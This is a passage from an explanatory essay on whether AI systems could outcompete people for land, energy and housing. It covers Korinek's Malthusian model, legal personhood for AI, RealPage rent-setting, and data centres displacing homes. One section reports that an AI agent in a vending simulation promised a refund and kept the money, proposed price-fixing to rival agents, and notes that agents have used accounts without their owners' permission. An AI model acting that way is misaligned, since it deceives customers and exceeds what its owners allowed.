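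The model by Ely and Szentes favours people by assuming that they control the electricity and own every firm, but it also assumes that nobody can correct faulty software or stop a machine from copying itself. In practice, AI firms now decide which AI models to train and can retrain or withdraw them, much as farmers decide which cattle to breed. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophy paper about a related argument by Dan Hendrycks, also finds the case that natural selection would make AI systems accumulate resources unconvincing as it stands. Ely and Szentes's model would become more relevant if AI systems designed and deployed their successors with little human checking. Biases towards using more resources could then build up because each was too small to notice.

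### Who would own the resources

To own land or money, an AI would have to be a legal person, meaning somebody or something that the law allows to hold property, make contracts and go to court. Companies are legal persons in this sense, and AI systems are not. An AI can still control assets that belong to someone else:

- A company can own land and let an AI decide what to buy and sell.
- A trustee can hold property under a trust and follow an AI's recommendations.
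- A person can open a bank or brokerage account and give an AI agent access to it.
- An AI can store the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet. The network accepts any payment made with the right key and doesn't check whether a person made it.

Holding a cryptocurrency key comes closest to making an AI independent, but it gives the AI control without legal ownership, so the AI couldn't sue if somebody took the coins. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law might also let a person set up a limited liability company, write an operating agreement that makes it follow an algorithm's decisions, and then leave, so that the company has no human members. Other lawyers dispute that courts would accept this.

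Several American states have moved to rule out legal personhood for AI, including Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025, House Bill 469, would do the same and also bar AI systems from owning property, including land, financial accounts and digital assets, and from serving as company directors or managers. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the European Commission consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the idea never became law. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the legal scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein proposed that AI systems should have the right to hold property, make contracts and sue. They argue that an AI with something to lose would have more reason to cooperate with people. Gans similarly suggests that AIs might accept property rules because the rules protect what they hold.

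A ban on AI ownership would prevent an AI from becoming rich in its own name and would give courts a person or company to hold responsible. It would do little about prices, because people nearby would face the same competition for farmland whether the buyer was a company or its AI.

In *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018), economist Anton Korinek suggests that something like this has already begun. He treats both people and machines as things that absorb resources to maintain, improve and multiply themselves, and he describes large technology companies as "harbingers" of artificially intelligent agents. These companies absorb a great deal to maintain and improve themselves, they accumulate wealth, and their shareholders have very little control over them. He lists several early signs, including rising prices for programmers and for land in Silicon Valley,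 workers' falling share of income, and technology companies' growing savings.

In Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Korinek adds that algorithms now often determine whether a company succeeds, and that much of what people used to say about employees applies to algorithms too. The article mentions algorithms that advise Vanguard's investors and others that help BP look for oil.

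Korinek's comparison illustrates how a company can keep expanding even if no one person needs more of what it buys. But shareholders who can't direct a company can still sell their shares when its value rises, and founders with special voting rights control some of the largest technology firms. The signs he lists also have other explanations. Land in Silicon Valley is expensive partly because local rules restrict building, and software companies can save a lot because they are profitable. His account is therefore better evidence that firms can absorb resources on a large scale than that algorithms are outside their owners' control.

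### What AI agents do with money and shared resources

Tests in which AI agents run a business give some idea of whether they gather resources when they can. *Project Vend* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs, describes how a version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees. It was far too generous, handing out discounts and selling metal cubes for less than they cost. It also failed to take up an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. The shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to under $800.

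A later model did much better in a simulation. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on average over a simulated year of running a vending machine. The model promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. In a version with competing agents, it proposed that they all charge the same prices, and it sold stock at a large markup to a rival that had run out.

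This looks more like the chess robot, but the agent had instructions to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so money was its goal from the start. Omohundro's claim is about agents that gather money for the sake of some other goal, which a vending machine simulation scored in dollars can't test. The simulation does show that an agent with an open-ended target may treat a promise to a customer as an avoidable cost. Outside such simulations, AI agents have sometimes used computers and accounts without their owners' permission.

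AI agents show a different weakness when they share resources. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), Giorgio Piatti and colleagues had five AI agents fish in an imaginary lake for up to twelve months. The lake starts with 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains at the end of each month doubles, up to a maximum of 100 tonnes. If each agent takes 10 tonnes a month, the lake refills and they can keep fishing indefinitely. If each takes 15, only 25 tonnes remain, and the next month starts with 50.

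Most of the models overfished and emptied the lake. Across this test and two similar ones, about a shared pasture and a polluted river, even the most successful model avoided collapse in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. The agents lasted longer when prompted to consider what would happen if everyone did the same. They destroyed a resource that would have made them all better off, which is waste rather than hoarding. The models tested are now old, so the failure rate may not apply to current ones. The pattern is still relevant to the AI scenario because it resembles Critch's story of competing firms that use up farmland and water.

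### Rent-setting software and empty flats

The nearest real case of algorithms linked to withheld housing involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to large landlords. In August 2024, the US Department of Justice and several states sued RealPage, alleging that competing landlords gave it private information about their rents and leases, and that its software used this information to help them all charge more.

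A landlord can earn more by leaving some homes empty. If a landlord with 100 flats can let 98 of them at $1,500 a month or 95 at $1,600, the higher rent brings in $152,000 instead of $147,000, although three more flats stand empty. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in 2022 that RealPage's chief executive at the time had told investors about a landlord with more than 40,000 flats that had aimed to keep 97 or 98 per cent of them occupied in its main markets. Using RealPage's software, the landlord found that it could earn more by raising rents and keeping 94 to 96 per cent occupied.

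In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that this kind of pricing cost tenants in affected buildings an average of $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The total corresponds to about 4.5 million homes. Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (2024), estimated that coordination raised rents by about $25 a month. They also found that in a downturn, buildings using pricing software cut rents faster and filled more flats than others, so the software doesn't always keep homes empty. Part of its effect is to help landlords respond faster to the market.

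The Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data to recommend current rents, and to train its models on private data only if that data is at least 12 months old. It also agreed to change features that discouraged landlords from cutting rents and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

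The higher rents went to the landlords, who owned the flats and could reject the software's recommendations, while RealPage earned fees for its product. The software did not need a drive to acquire anything, because the landlords already had a reason to want higher rents and it helped them work out how many flats they could afford to leave empty.

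## A model of people and machines competing for land

The landlords who used RealPage's software kept the gains because they owned the flats. In 2018, Anton Korinek modeled how the human population and its wages would change if machines could own property too. His model is a formal version of the AI scenario, simple enough to solve by hand.

The model builds on Malthus. When people have more than they need, more children survive, and the population grows on the same land until a typical worker earns just enough to stay alive and raise a replacement. Korinek and Stiglitz think this describes most of human history until about 1800. Better technology and people's choice to have fewer children helped rich countries escape.

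### Treating people and machines alike

In Korinek's model, people and machines both absorb resources, supply labour and multiply. Korinek drops economists' usual distinction between a person's food, which they count as consumption, and a server's electricity, which they count as a cost of production. The number of people stays constant when each absorbs a certain amount of resources, grows when each absorbs more, and shrinks when each absorbs less. Machines also have such a threshold, although their "growth" includes becoming more capable as well as more numerous.

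His simplest version has a single product, which feeds people and powers machines. This formula gives the amount produced:

Y = T^α (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^(1−α)

- Y is total output.
- T is the fixed input, such as land.
- L_h and L_m are the numbers of people and machines, counted in units. A unit could be a million people.
- A_h and A_m are the amounts of work that one unit of people and one unit of machines do.
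- α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much production depends on land. In a competitive market it is also the share of output that landowners receive as rent. The remaining share, 1−α, pays for labour.

The subsistence needs s_h and s_m are the amounts of output that a unit of people and a unit of machines must use for their numbers to stay constant.

The formula adds human and machine labour together, so they are perfect substitutes. If A_h is 1 and A_m is 4, one machine can replace four people at any job. A person's wage equals their marginal product:

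wage = (1−α) A_h T^α / (A_h L_h + A_m L_m)^α

Every machine that starts work makes the bottom of this fraction larger and so lowers the wage.

### The same technology with different owners

An example with round numbers shows how much depends on ownership. Let α be 0.5, let T, A_h, s_h and s_m all be 1, and let A_m be 4. A machine then needs as much as a person and does four times the work, and output is the square root of the total work done.

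Without machines, L units of people produce √L and need L. The two are equal when L is 1, so the land supports 1 unit of people. Half of what each person needs comes from wages and half from rent.

Now suppose people own the land and the machines. They add machines as long as each additional machine produces at least the 1 unit of output it needs to run. A machine's marginal product is 2 divided by the square root of total work, which falls to 1 when total work reaches 4. Output is then 2, which supports 2 units of people and machines altogether, since each needs 1. For them to do 4 units of work, there must be 1.33 units of people and 0.67 units of machines. There are more people than before, but the wage has halved to 0.25. That covers a quarter of what a person needs, and rent covers the rest.

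If machines own the land, they keep the rent and use it to multiply. L machines produce 2√L units of output and need L units to keep running, so their number stops growing at 4. Total work is then 16, and a person's wage would be 0.125, an eighth of what a person needs to live.

If people own five ninths of the land and machines own the rest, the land supports exactly as many people as it did before there were machines.

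| Who owns the land | Units of people | Units of machines | Output | Wage, where a person needs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no machines | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| People, with machines | 1.33 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.25 |
| People five ninths, machines four ninths | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.17 |
| Machines | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0.125 |

The last three rows use the same technology and differ only in land ownership, so ownership explains the differences in the total number of people. Technology determines whether machines are worth running, which in this example requires A_m to reach 2. Below that level, a machine uses up more than it adds, so people who own everything do best without machines, whereas above it machines help people who own them.

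But "people" in the table means people as a group, and the model doesn't divide them into rich and poor. A worker who owns no land has only the wage, which is far below subsistence whether the landowner is a machine or another person. A few families could own all the land and machines and live very well while everyone else went hungry, so keeping property in human hands isn't enough to protect landless workers.

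### The long-run result and its exceptions

Korinek also asks what happens if machines become ever more productive. In his general model, with many goods, people's wages and numbers both fall towards zero unless one of three exceptions holds:

- Machines hold no property. People then receive all the rent, as in the second row of the table. If A_m rises to 100, the land supports about 25 units of people. Their wage falls to 0.01, so they live almost entirely on rent.
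- Machines have no use for any of the fixed inputs that go into human goods. An AI industry in space might qualify. One on earth that needed only electricity would not, if the same electricity could have heated homes or made fertiliser.
- Human labour is essential to making something that machines can't do without. If only people could repair power lines, for example, more machines would mean more demand for repairs, and wages would rise.

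By definition, AGI makes the third exception unlikely, but some jobs might stay human for other reasons. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) lists several, including therapists, athletes and priests, whose customers may insist on a human being. These jobs don't satisfy the exception, because the customers are people. If a therapist pays a priest and the priest pays a footballer, money moves among people, but they can't buy any more land or food from the machines. Two other kinds of work on Korinek's list come closer to satisfying it. AI systems may need people to judge whether their behaviour still matches human values, and the law currently requires company officers to be human. A legal requirement could make human work essential even if machines could do it better, though only for a few people and only until the law changed.

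The first exception may be stricter than necessary, because people in the one-product example can survive without owning everything. If they keep a tenth of the land, the land supports 0.22 units of people when A_m is 4 and 4.8 units when A_m is 100, because the rent on their tenth grows with the economy. In the long run, their numbers fall towards zero only if their share of the land keeps shrinking faster than machine productivity grows.

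Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that people might sell their land to AI because they may be less patient than machines, and because an AI that earns more from a field can offer more for it than any human buyer. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore consider forbidding such sales.

### How the decline might happen

Korinek's example compares situations in which numbers have stopped changing, and does not describe the years in between. Korinek and Stiglitz describe those years in a story that they admit requires "a certain suspension of disbelief". The story assumes that people can't or don't own AI systems. They think ownership could last while AI is only somewhat more intelligent than people, because people could still threaten to switch off the computers. If the gap grew very large, they say, people would be like a two-year-old trying to assert property rights over adults.

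Machines gain an advantage in this model because AI becomes more productive relative to people and cheaper to multiply. Korinek and Stiglitz assume that the computing power a dollar buys keeps doubling about every two years, which makes it 32 times greater after a decade. Human bodies hardly change, so people still need about as much food and space as ever.

At first, humanity as a whole gains. AI systems mainly need things like silicon, which people don't use for food or housing, so they raise the price of land and energy only modestly. Goods become cheaper. Programmers and patent owners do well, while people whose skills AI can replace lose income. Most people would probably see this as an ordinary productivity boom.

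As AI systems multiply, they compete harder for land and energy, which raises prices beyond what many people can pay. Housing could become a problem before food does. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that even if wages hold up, rich landowners may take over the centre of a city and leave workers with cheaper homes at the edge and long commutes.

Eventually people have to consume so little that their numbers decline. Korinek and Stiglitz mention strange ways of getting by on less, such as taking drugs that reduce the body's need for energy or moving one's mind into a computer simulation. They don't expect mass starvation. The population might shrink because couples decide that, given the cost of space and education, they can't afford enough children to replace themselves.

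Low birth rates can shrink a population quickly. Women need to have about 2.1 children each to keep numbers steady. If they have 1.4, each generation is a third smaller than the last, and after five generations about 13 per cent of the original number remain. Birth rates in most rich countries are already below replacement, and they began falling long before modern AI. A further fall would therefore be poor evidence that Korinek and Stiglitz's last stage had begun.

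In the worked example, s_h is the amount that keeps the human population constant, so it includes what people need to raise children. People with slightly less than s_h might live in reasonable comfort and have small families. Hunger sets in only at much lower incomes, such as the 0.125 that a person could earn on land owned by machines.

The competitors could also be enhanced humans. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a future in which the wealthiest people pay to enhance their intelligence and become so much more intelligent than everyone else that they are in effect a separate species. The rest of the population could then face the same competition for land and energy. This version doesn't require AI to have property rights, because enhanced people would already have them.

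### An economy without human customers

In the last row of the table, output is twice as high as when people own everything, although there are no people to buy any of it. Firms can have paying customers without selling anything to households. A mine can sell copper to a firm that makes servers, the firm can sell servers to a data centre, and the data centre can sell design work to the mine. Critics of the AI scenario sometimes object that an economy without people is impossible because firms need customers, but Korinek rejects this as a fallacy. In a later presentation, *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) concludes that "an economy of the machines by the machines for the machines is possible". The machines don't have to be conscious. He gives computer viruses as an example of software that already absorbs resources outside the market.

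Spending on machines is demand like any other, as he says, but firms looking for profit would not necessarily create an economy with no people in it. In the last row of the table, one more machine adds 0.5 units of output and uses 1 unit, and rent from the land makes up the difference. An owner who wanted to make money would switch that machine off and keep the rent. Machines reach 4 units only if their owners spend the rent on more machines for the sake of having more machines. Korinek and Stiglitz describe AI entities in this position as "living for themselves". Ordinary firms with human shareholders would stop much earlier, at the 0.67 units in the second row.

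So control of property would have to move from people to machines. Korinek suggests that a sufficiently intelligent machine might keep part of what it produced because its owner couldn't supervise it properly. Once it had some property, it could accumulate more by being more productive or more patient than people. It might also use force.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a less complete version in their supply-chain route, where people are still present but producers lose interest in them. They expect the effects to appear gradually and unevenly. Goods for people that take a lot of land, energy or material would become more expensive first, and some necessities might later disappear from the market. Entertainment and drugs that make people feel good could stay cheap, because AI would lower the cost of the thinking that goes into them. They argue this from incentives and offer no data.

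Small markets today suggest that producers wouldn't stop selling to people just because people's share of spending became very small. Iceland has about 400,000 people and accounts for roughly 0.03 per cent of world output. It imports most of its grain, and its shops are full. Grain exporters sell to Icelanders even though Americans spend far more, because an Icelandic buyer who pays the world price is as good as any other.

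Small markets do fail when a product has a high fixed cost. Developing a drug costs a great deal whether it has five thousand patients or five million. In the decade before the United States passed the Orphan Drug Act in 1983, companies brought fewer than ten drugs for rare diseases to the American market, and patients went without treatment for the reason Kulveit and colleagues give. The Act offered tax credits and seven years of exclusive sales, and companies have since introduced hundreds of drugs for rare diseases. It helped some patients, but most rare diseases still have no approved treatment.

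Some necessities have the same problem. Suppose a waterworks costs 3 million dollars a year to run, however many homes it supplies. With 10,000 households, each pays 300 dollars. If only 2,000 households can still pay, the bill rises to 1,500 dollars, and some of those households will drop out too. The supply-chain route is most plausible for services like this, and less plausible for power lines, ports and roads, which AI firms would also need and so would help pay for.

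Cheap machine labour should make small groups easier to serve. Korinek expects robots to take longer to learn jobs in small markets, such as restoring antique clocks, but still to learn them faster than a new human apprentice would. If robots can build and run a bakery cheaply, a few hundred customers may be enough to keep it open. The bakery would still need land and electricity, and if a data centre bids up their prices, bread may cost more than customers can pay. The bakery would then close however many customers it had. So, except for services with high fixed costs, the supply-chain route mostly reduces to the price route.

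### How much depends on the assumptions

Nobody in Korinek's worked example plans ahead. When people own the land, they multiply until each has only just enough, as Malthus expected. Real families already limit births. If people in the second row of the table kept their numbers at 1 unit, each would have 1.25 times what they need, or 25 times with A_m at 100. So when people own the land, population growth causes their poverty, and the machines make them richer.

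Foresight might also change who ends up owning the land. Someone who expects it to become very valuable has a reason to keep it, and a buyer who expects the same has to offer a high price now. This doesn't help people who own no land.

The 2018 model also has no government that could tax the machines. Korinek and the economist Lee Lockwood later studied such a tax in *Public finance in the age of AI* (2026), which models an economy where an AI controls the capital and spends part of the output on its own goals. People live entirely on a tax on the AI's capital. A high tax gives them more today but leaves less capital to tax later. Under the simplest assumptions, the best tax rate depends only on how much people prefer consuming now to consuming later, and comes to about 4 per cent a year.

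Suppose the AI starts with 100 units of capital and has 120 after a year of production and spending on its own goals. The government takes 4.8 units for people and leaves 115.2. If this continues, people's income grows by about 15 per cent a year. Korinek and Lockwood also calculate that if people are less willing to postpone consumption, the best tax rate is about 11 per cent.

A small tax can support people here because capital grows without limit and nothing in this part of the model is in fixed supply. In the land model, the nearest equivalent is a tax on rent. If machines own all the land, taking five ninths of their rent and giving it to people has the same effect as giving people five ninths of the land. Korinek and Stiglitz add that such a tax doesn't discourage production, because nobody can respond to it by making less land. Both taxes work only if the government wants to collect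 them and the AI can't refuse to pay.

Land may not be as fixed as the model's T is. Korinek notes that high land prices have encouraged people to build upwards, and might eventually lead machines to settle beyond earth. Energy is even less fixed. Korinek and Stiglitz estimated in 2017 that people used only about 0.1 per cent of the energy the earth receives from the sun. They also find that if investment can increase every input, wages may not fall in the long run, because buildings and equipment increase along with machine labour.

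In the worked example, a single increase in land raises the wage only temporarily. If T doubles and machines own the land, the number of machines also doubles and the wage returns to 0.125. More land raises the wage permanently only if the supply continues to grow fast enough to keep up with the machines. New ways of getting more from each acre would have the same effect, and in Korinek and Stiglitz's account they eventually determine how fast the whole economy can grow.

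The value of α affects how soon land becomes a problem. At 0.5, landowners receive half of all income, which suits a farming economy better than a modern one. If α is 0.1, the wage on land owned by machines still falls to 0.225, less than a quarter of subsistence, but only when there are 262,144 units of machines, compared with 4 when α is 0.5. An economy that depends little on land could add machines for a very long time before land became scarce enough to push wages that low.

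The result also requires machines to multiply until they only break even. When people own the machines, this means that one more machine adds just enough to pay for its upkeep. A few firms that controlled the supply of chips could stop well short of that point to keep machines scarce and profitable, which would also keep wages higher. Korinek cites an Nvidia AI chip that cost about 60,000 dollars in 2024, partly because so few could be made. He expected the same computing power to become much cheaper within a few years. As long as a machine earns more than it costs, other investors have a reason to build competing ones, so a shortage of chips probably only delays the break-even point. The worked example doesn't estimate the delay, and its final wage is the same whether machines take ten years or three hundred to fill the land.

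## What data centres take from homes and farms today

Machines take up very little of the world's land so far, but they have begun to compete for some of it. The second of the five conditions is that what AI systems or their owners buy uses the same fixed inputs as food and housing. Data centres, the large buildings full of servers on which AI runs, are the obvious place to test this because they need the same things as a new suburb: flat land, a strong electricity supply and a large building crew.

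The buyers are companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and their customers are people and ordinary businesses. Data centres also stream films and store company records, so only part of their growth comes from AI. They are a good example of how a lucrative new use of land affects the people who were using it before, but poor evidence of what AI systems would buy with their own money.

### Outbidding house builders

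Northern Virginia, on the edge of Washington, D.C., has more data centre capacity than any other region in the world. In 2021 and 2022 the house builder Stanley Martin bought about 270 acres there, in Bristow, for $51 million, and got permission to build 516 houses. The Builder's Daily's *Land 'Heavy,' Future Ready* (2025) gives the company's account of what followed. Data centre developers asked to buy the site, and Stanley Martin refused because the permission had been so hard to get. Then prices rose so far that it changed its mind, applied to use the land for data centres, and spent two years defending the application in court. In late 2025 Amazon paid $700 million for about 188.5 acres of the site, according to Virginia Business' *Amazon buys 189 acres in Prince William tech park for $700M* (2025).

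Stanley Martin had paid about $190,000 an acre, and Amazon paid about $3.7 million an acre. Spread across the 516 planned houses, Amazon's price comes to $1.36 million in land per house. The median Northern Virginia home sold for $750,000 in 2025, including both land and building, according to *Servers Over Shelter*, a paper from the National Association of Home Builders, a US trade group. No house builder could have matched Amazon's price and still found buyers.

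Other sites in the region have also gone to data centres instead of homes. In *Big Tech Is Buying Up America’s Land—and Home Builders Can’t Compete*, a *Wall Street Journal* article, Parker (2026) describes how the owner of a plot a few miles from Bristow, with rights to build 250 homes, sold it to a data centre developer for $31 million. In neighbouring Loudoun County, a data centre is going up where a developer once planned 800 homes.

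Land prices have also jumped in Georgia and Texas.

| Site | Earlier price per acre | Recent price per acre | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bristow, Virginia | $190,000 (2021–22) | $3.7 million (2025) | about 20 times |
| Lamar County, Georgia | under $3,600 (2023) | $274,000 (2025) | more than 75 times |
| Route 67 near Dallas, Texas | $20,000–40,000 (about 2023) | over $350,000 in places (2026) | 9 to 17 times |

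The Georgia figures come from *What data center companies are spending for Georgia land might shock you* (*The Atlanta Journal-Constitution*, 2026). Amazon bought the land in an industrial park an hour south of Atlanta, where it was most likely competing with factories. Georgia's top economic development official has publicly asked data centre companies to leave the state's best industrial sites alone. But the head of PulteGroup, a large house builder, told the newspaper that data centres had tripled or quadrupled the value of some land that would otherwise have gone to housing. The Texas prices are weaker evidence because they come from one local land developer, and the higher figure applies only in some places.

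The National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) claims that data centre companies will pay 30 to 50 times what developers are used to paying for land. NAHB represents firms that want cheaper land, and its figure compares a few of the most expensive deals with the median land price across a whole county. The expensive sites tend to come with power, water and planning permission, which a median acre usually lacks. NAHB itself calls the comparison imperfect. In Bristow, the same land was sold twice, the second time for about 20 times the first price. This is a fairer comparison, though some of the increase came from new planning permission.

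House builders that already own land can profit greatly from this. Stanley Martin made far more from selling its fields than it could have made from 516 houses. Toll Brothers, another builder, reported record earnings for the second quarter of 2024 and said the $185 million sale of a Loudoun County site to a data centre developer was a major reason. Like the landowner in the field example, the builders gained from the higher price because they owned the land, while people who had hoped to buy one of the houses got nothing.

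### How much of the housing shortage this explains

Northern Virginia is short of more than 75,000 homes, according to an estate agents' association that Parker cites. The three sites in Bristow, Loudoun and nearby would have held 1,566 homes, or about 2 per cent of the shortage. There are surely other such sites, but builders might never have finished all 1,566 homes, since local officials and residents had already objected to the plan for 800.

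Opposition to new housing has also stopped homes from being built in the region. Parker reports that Jeanine Lawson, who was elected a Prince William County supervisor in 2014 on a promise to limit house building, helped to defeat a development of 1,600 homes that year. A school planner had warned that the local high schools were heading for serious overcrowding. The decision prevented about as many homes as the three data centre deals.

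Nobody appears to have published a count of the homes that data centres have displaced. The best official evidence is *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's auditor, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC). JLARC estimates that data centres accounted for 20 to 30 per cent of the land developed in Loudoun and Prince William counties between 2013 and 2021. Both counties were growing fast, so JLARC reasons that some of this land would otherwise have gone to housing, shops and offices, or distribution centres, but it doesn't estimate how much would have gone to each.

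JLARC adds that data centre development had increased by 50 per cent since 2021. Parker takes this to mean that the three years after 2021 brought 50 per cent more development than the previous nine years combined. JLARC's wording fits a smaller increase, in which the total grew by half. If data centres covered 1,000 acres in 2021, Parker's reading would add 1,500 acres, while the smaller increase would add 500.

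Steve Alloy, Stanley Martin's chief executive, says data centres do not seriously crowd out housing, because very few places suit both. His own sale is an exception, and he has a reason to play the problem down, but his claim has some support. JLARC found that over 60 per cent of Virginia's data centres are more than 500 feet from land zoned for homes, mostly in industrial or commercial areas. It also expects the overlap to grow as developers run out of ideal sites and look closer to neighbourhoods.

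A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how many homes data centres could displace in the near future. The property industry often repeats a projection that new data centres worldwide will need about 40,000 acres over five years. At the 1.9 homes an acre that Stanley Martin had planned in Bristow, that land would hold about 76,000 homes. NAHB estimates the American shortage at about 1.5 million homes, so even if every new data centre in the world took American housing land, the lost homes would equal about 5 per cent of the shortage. At twice the density, they would equal about 10 per cent. The real share must be much lower, because many of the sites are in other countries, in industrial parks, or in fields where nobody meant to build homes.

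The national average understates the effect in places like Loudoun County, where data centres cluster. But data centres are at most a small cause of the American housing shortage. Parker notes that high interest rates and other financial constraints have held back house building nationwide.

### What happens to house prices

If data centres take enough land from housing, nearby homes should become more expensive. This is hard to measure because companies choose places with good infrastructure and growing economies, where prices would have risen anyway.

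Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, a summary of research by Dany Bahar and Greg Wright, compares areas that got a data centre with areas where companies announced one and then cancelled it. The two groups should be similar because companies had chosen both. After the first large data centre opened, home prices rose 2 to 5 per cent more than in the comparison areas, while wages did not change. That adds $8,000 to $20,000 to the price of a $400,000 home.

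Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, used a different method and also found that house prices went up. They predicted each American county's data centre growth from how fast the industry grew abroad and how well placed the county was for data centres decades ago, neither of which the county's recent economy could have influenced. They judged how well placed a county was by its distance from long-distance fibre-optic cables and its share of the college-educated urban population in 1980. House prices rose more in counties with higher predicted growth. A later version of the paper, with different historical measures, has the same result.

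Neither paper separates the effect of competition for land on housing prices from other effects. Data centres bring construction work and some permanent jobs, and workers who move to the area need homes, so prices could rise even if nobody would have built homes on the data centre's land. Data centres also pay a lot of property tax, which has let some counties lower the rate for homeowners and may make homes there more attractive.

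*The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu, 2026), a Princeton thesis, compares homes in Virginia and Texas within 1.5 miles of a new data centre with homes 5 to 10 miles away. Medium-sized and large data centres reduced nearby house prices by 1.3 to 1.8 per cent, and rents fell too. Small ones had no measurable effect. Liu attributes the lower prices and rents to large data centres being unpleasant to live near. Many neighbours in Virginia complain of a constant hum.

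The results can all be right, because Liu measures how much people dislike living near a data centre, while the county studies measure how home prices respond across the whole area. Homes 1 mile and 10 miles from a data centre are in much the same housing market, so if the area has less land for building, both groups become more expensive and comparing them doesn't show the increase.

Property industry research mostly examines whether data centres lower house prices, as homeowners fear. Realtor.com, an American property website, found that sale prices rise about 1 per cent in the first year after a large data centre is built and that the difference disappears by the second, according to Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*. The National Association of Realtors sees no sign of weaker housing markets in counties with many data centres (Real Estate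 News, 2026). These findings are reassuring for homeowners, but lower prices would have helped tenants hoping to buy.

### Electricians and concrete

Data centres also compete with home builders for construction workers. The industry told JLARC that about 1,500 workers are on site at the height of construction, and that each building takes 12 to 18 months. A construction supplier in Virginia said that data centres made up a third to a half of its current projects and nearly two thirds of its backlog. Neil Koebl, a builder in Georgia who is struggling to find skilled workers, told Parker that Amazon would put more wire into one building than he had put into all the houses he had ever built.

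The property news service Inman (2026) also reports that data centre developers are poaching house builders' electricians. MPA's *Could data centers harm the US housing market?*, from the mortgage trade press, argues that higher wages for electricians and heating engineers can leave a barely profitable housing scheme without financing. None of these reports measures how many homes builders have delayed or cancelled as a result.

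But the supply of electricians, unlike the supply of land, can grow. A union in Northern Virginia told JLARC that its apprentice courses had grown from 300 people to 500 in a few years because of demand from data centres. Training takes years, so house builders may face high wages for some time, but higher pay also attracts new workers, who should eventually ease the shortage. The boom is good for electricians. A fully trained one in Virginia can earn about $56 an hour.

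### Electricity bills

Economists disagree about whether data centres have raised household electricity bills. The effect depends largely on whether the grid has spare capacity. Suppose a town's power plants and lines cost $60 million a year to own, and fuel costs 4 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the town uses a billion kilowatt-hours a year, the price must be 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover these costs. A data centre that uses another half a billion from the existing plants helps to pay for them, and the price falls to 8 cents. But if the data centre requires new plants and lines that cost another $45 million a year, and everyone shares the bill, the price rises to 11 cents.

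In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) conclude that the United States was in the first situation until recently. They estimate that data centre growth lowered residential electricity prices by about 6 per cent between 2019 and 2024. In Virginia, data centres use over a fifth of the electricity, yet prices rose no faster than average.

Companies might have put data centres in states where power was going to stay cheap. To rule this out, Watten and colleagues used the length of motorway that a 1947 federal plan gave each state. They argue that this length helps predict where data centres went but, once a state's population and output are taken into account, does not otherwise affect electricity prices. Motorway length is a fairly weak predictor, so the 6 per cent figure is uncertain, although their tests still reject a price rise. Two of the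 three economists work for the Electric Power Research Institute, the power industry's research body.

Other research, however, links data centres to higher electricity prices. In a Fortune article (2026), economists report that retail prices rose about 5 per cent after a data centre began operating. They looked only at counties where one utility's territory was small enough to isolate the effect, and they caution that the figure doesn't apply everywhere. Alvarez and colleagues also find higher prices in counties with more data centre growth. Watten and colleagues compare whole states, so prices could rise locally while falling across the state.

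Timing may matter more, because Watten and colleagues' figures stop in 2024 and they warn that a shortage of new supply could reverse their result. That may already have begun in the area served by PJM, which runs the grid for 65 million people in 13 states. PJM holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand is highest. The cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion in one year, and Brookings attributes nearly two thirds of the increase to data centres. That share is about $8 billion, or $125 a year for each person in the area, though households pay less than this because businesses pay part of it.

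American residential electricity prices rose about 32 per cent between July 2020 and July 2025, but data centres can't account for most of the rise. Between 2021 and 2024, electricity prices rose roughly in line with other prices. In California, where electricity prices rose nearly 40 per cent, the main cause was the cost of wildfires.

The most detailed forecast is from JLARC, which found in 2024 that data centres were paying their full share of costs under the existing rules. But it expected other customers to end up paying for some of the new infrastructure, because so much would be needed so quickly. By 2040, a typical household served by Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, could pay an extra $14 to $37 a month in 2024 dollars. The lower figure assumes that utilities meet only half of the expected demand. In 2023, such a household paid $90 a month for generating and transmitting power.

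An extra $37 a month is a real loss for a poor family, which can't cut its electricity use by much, but it is still far from losing access to power. Most of the increase would also come from building new power plants, which is possible because the supply of electricity, unlike that of land, can grow.

New power plants and lines take a long time to build. Even with no climate rules to follow, Virginia would need a large new gas plant every two years for 15 years to meet just half of the expected demand. Until the plants and lines exist, a full grid is much like a field of fixed size, where one user can take more only if others get less.

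### Waiting for a connection in West London

In 2022, the Greater London Authority warned developers in the West London boroughs of Hillingdon, Ealing and Hounslow that large new housing schemes might have to wait until 2035 for an electricity connection. The three boroughs had been building about a tenth of London's new homes. Data centres had clustered along the fibre-optic cables beside the M4 motorway, and their operators had together requested as much power as several towns use.

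Connections in Britain then generally went to whoever had applied first, so a house builder could not have got ahead of a data centre by paying more. A data centre could also secure enough capacity for years of growth and leave part of it unused while homes waited. This is withholding in the sense used earlier, though the operator only wanted to be sure of having power later.

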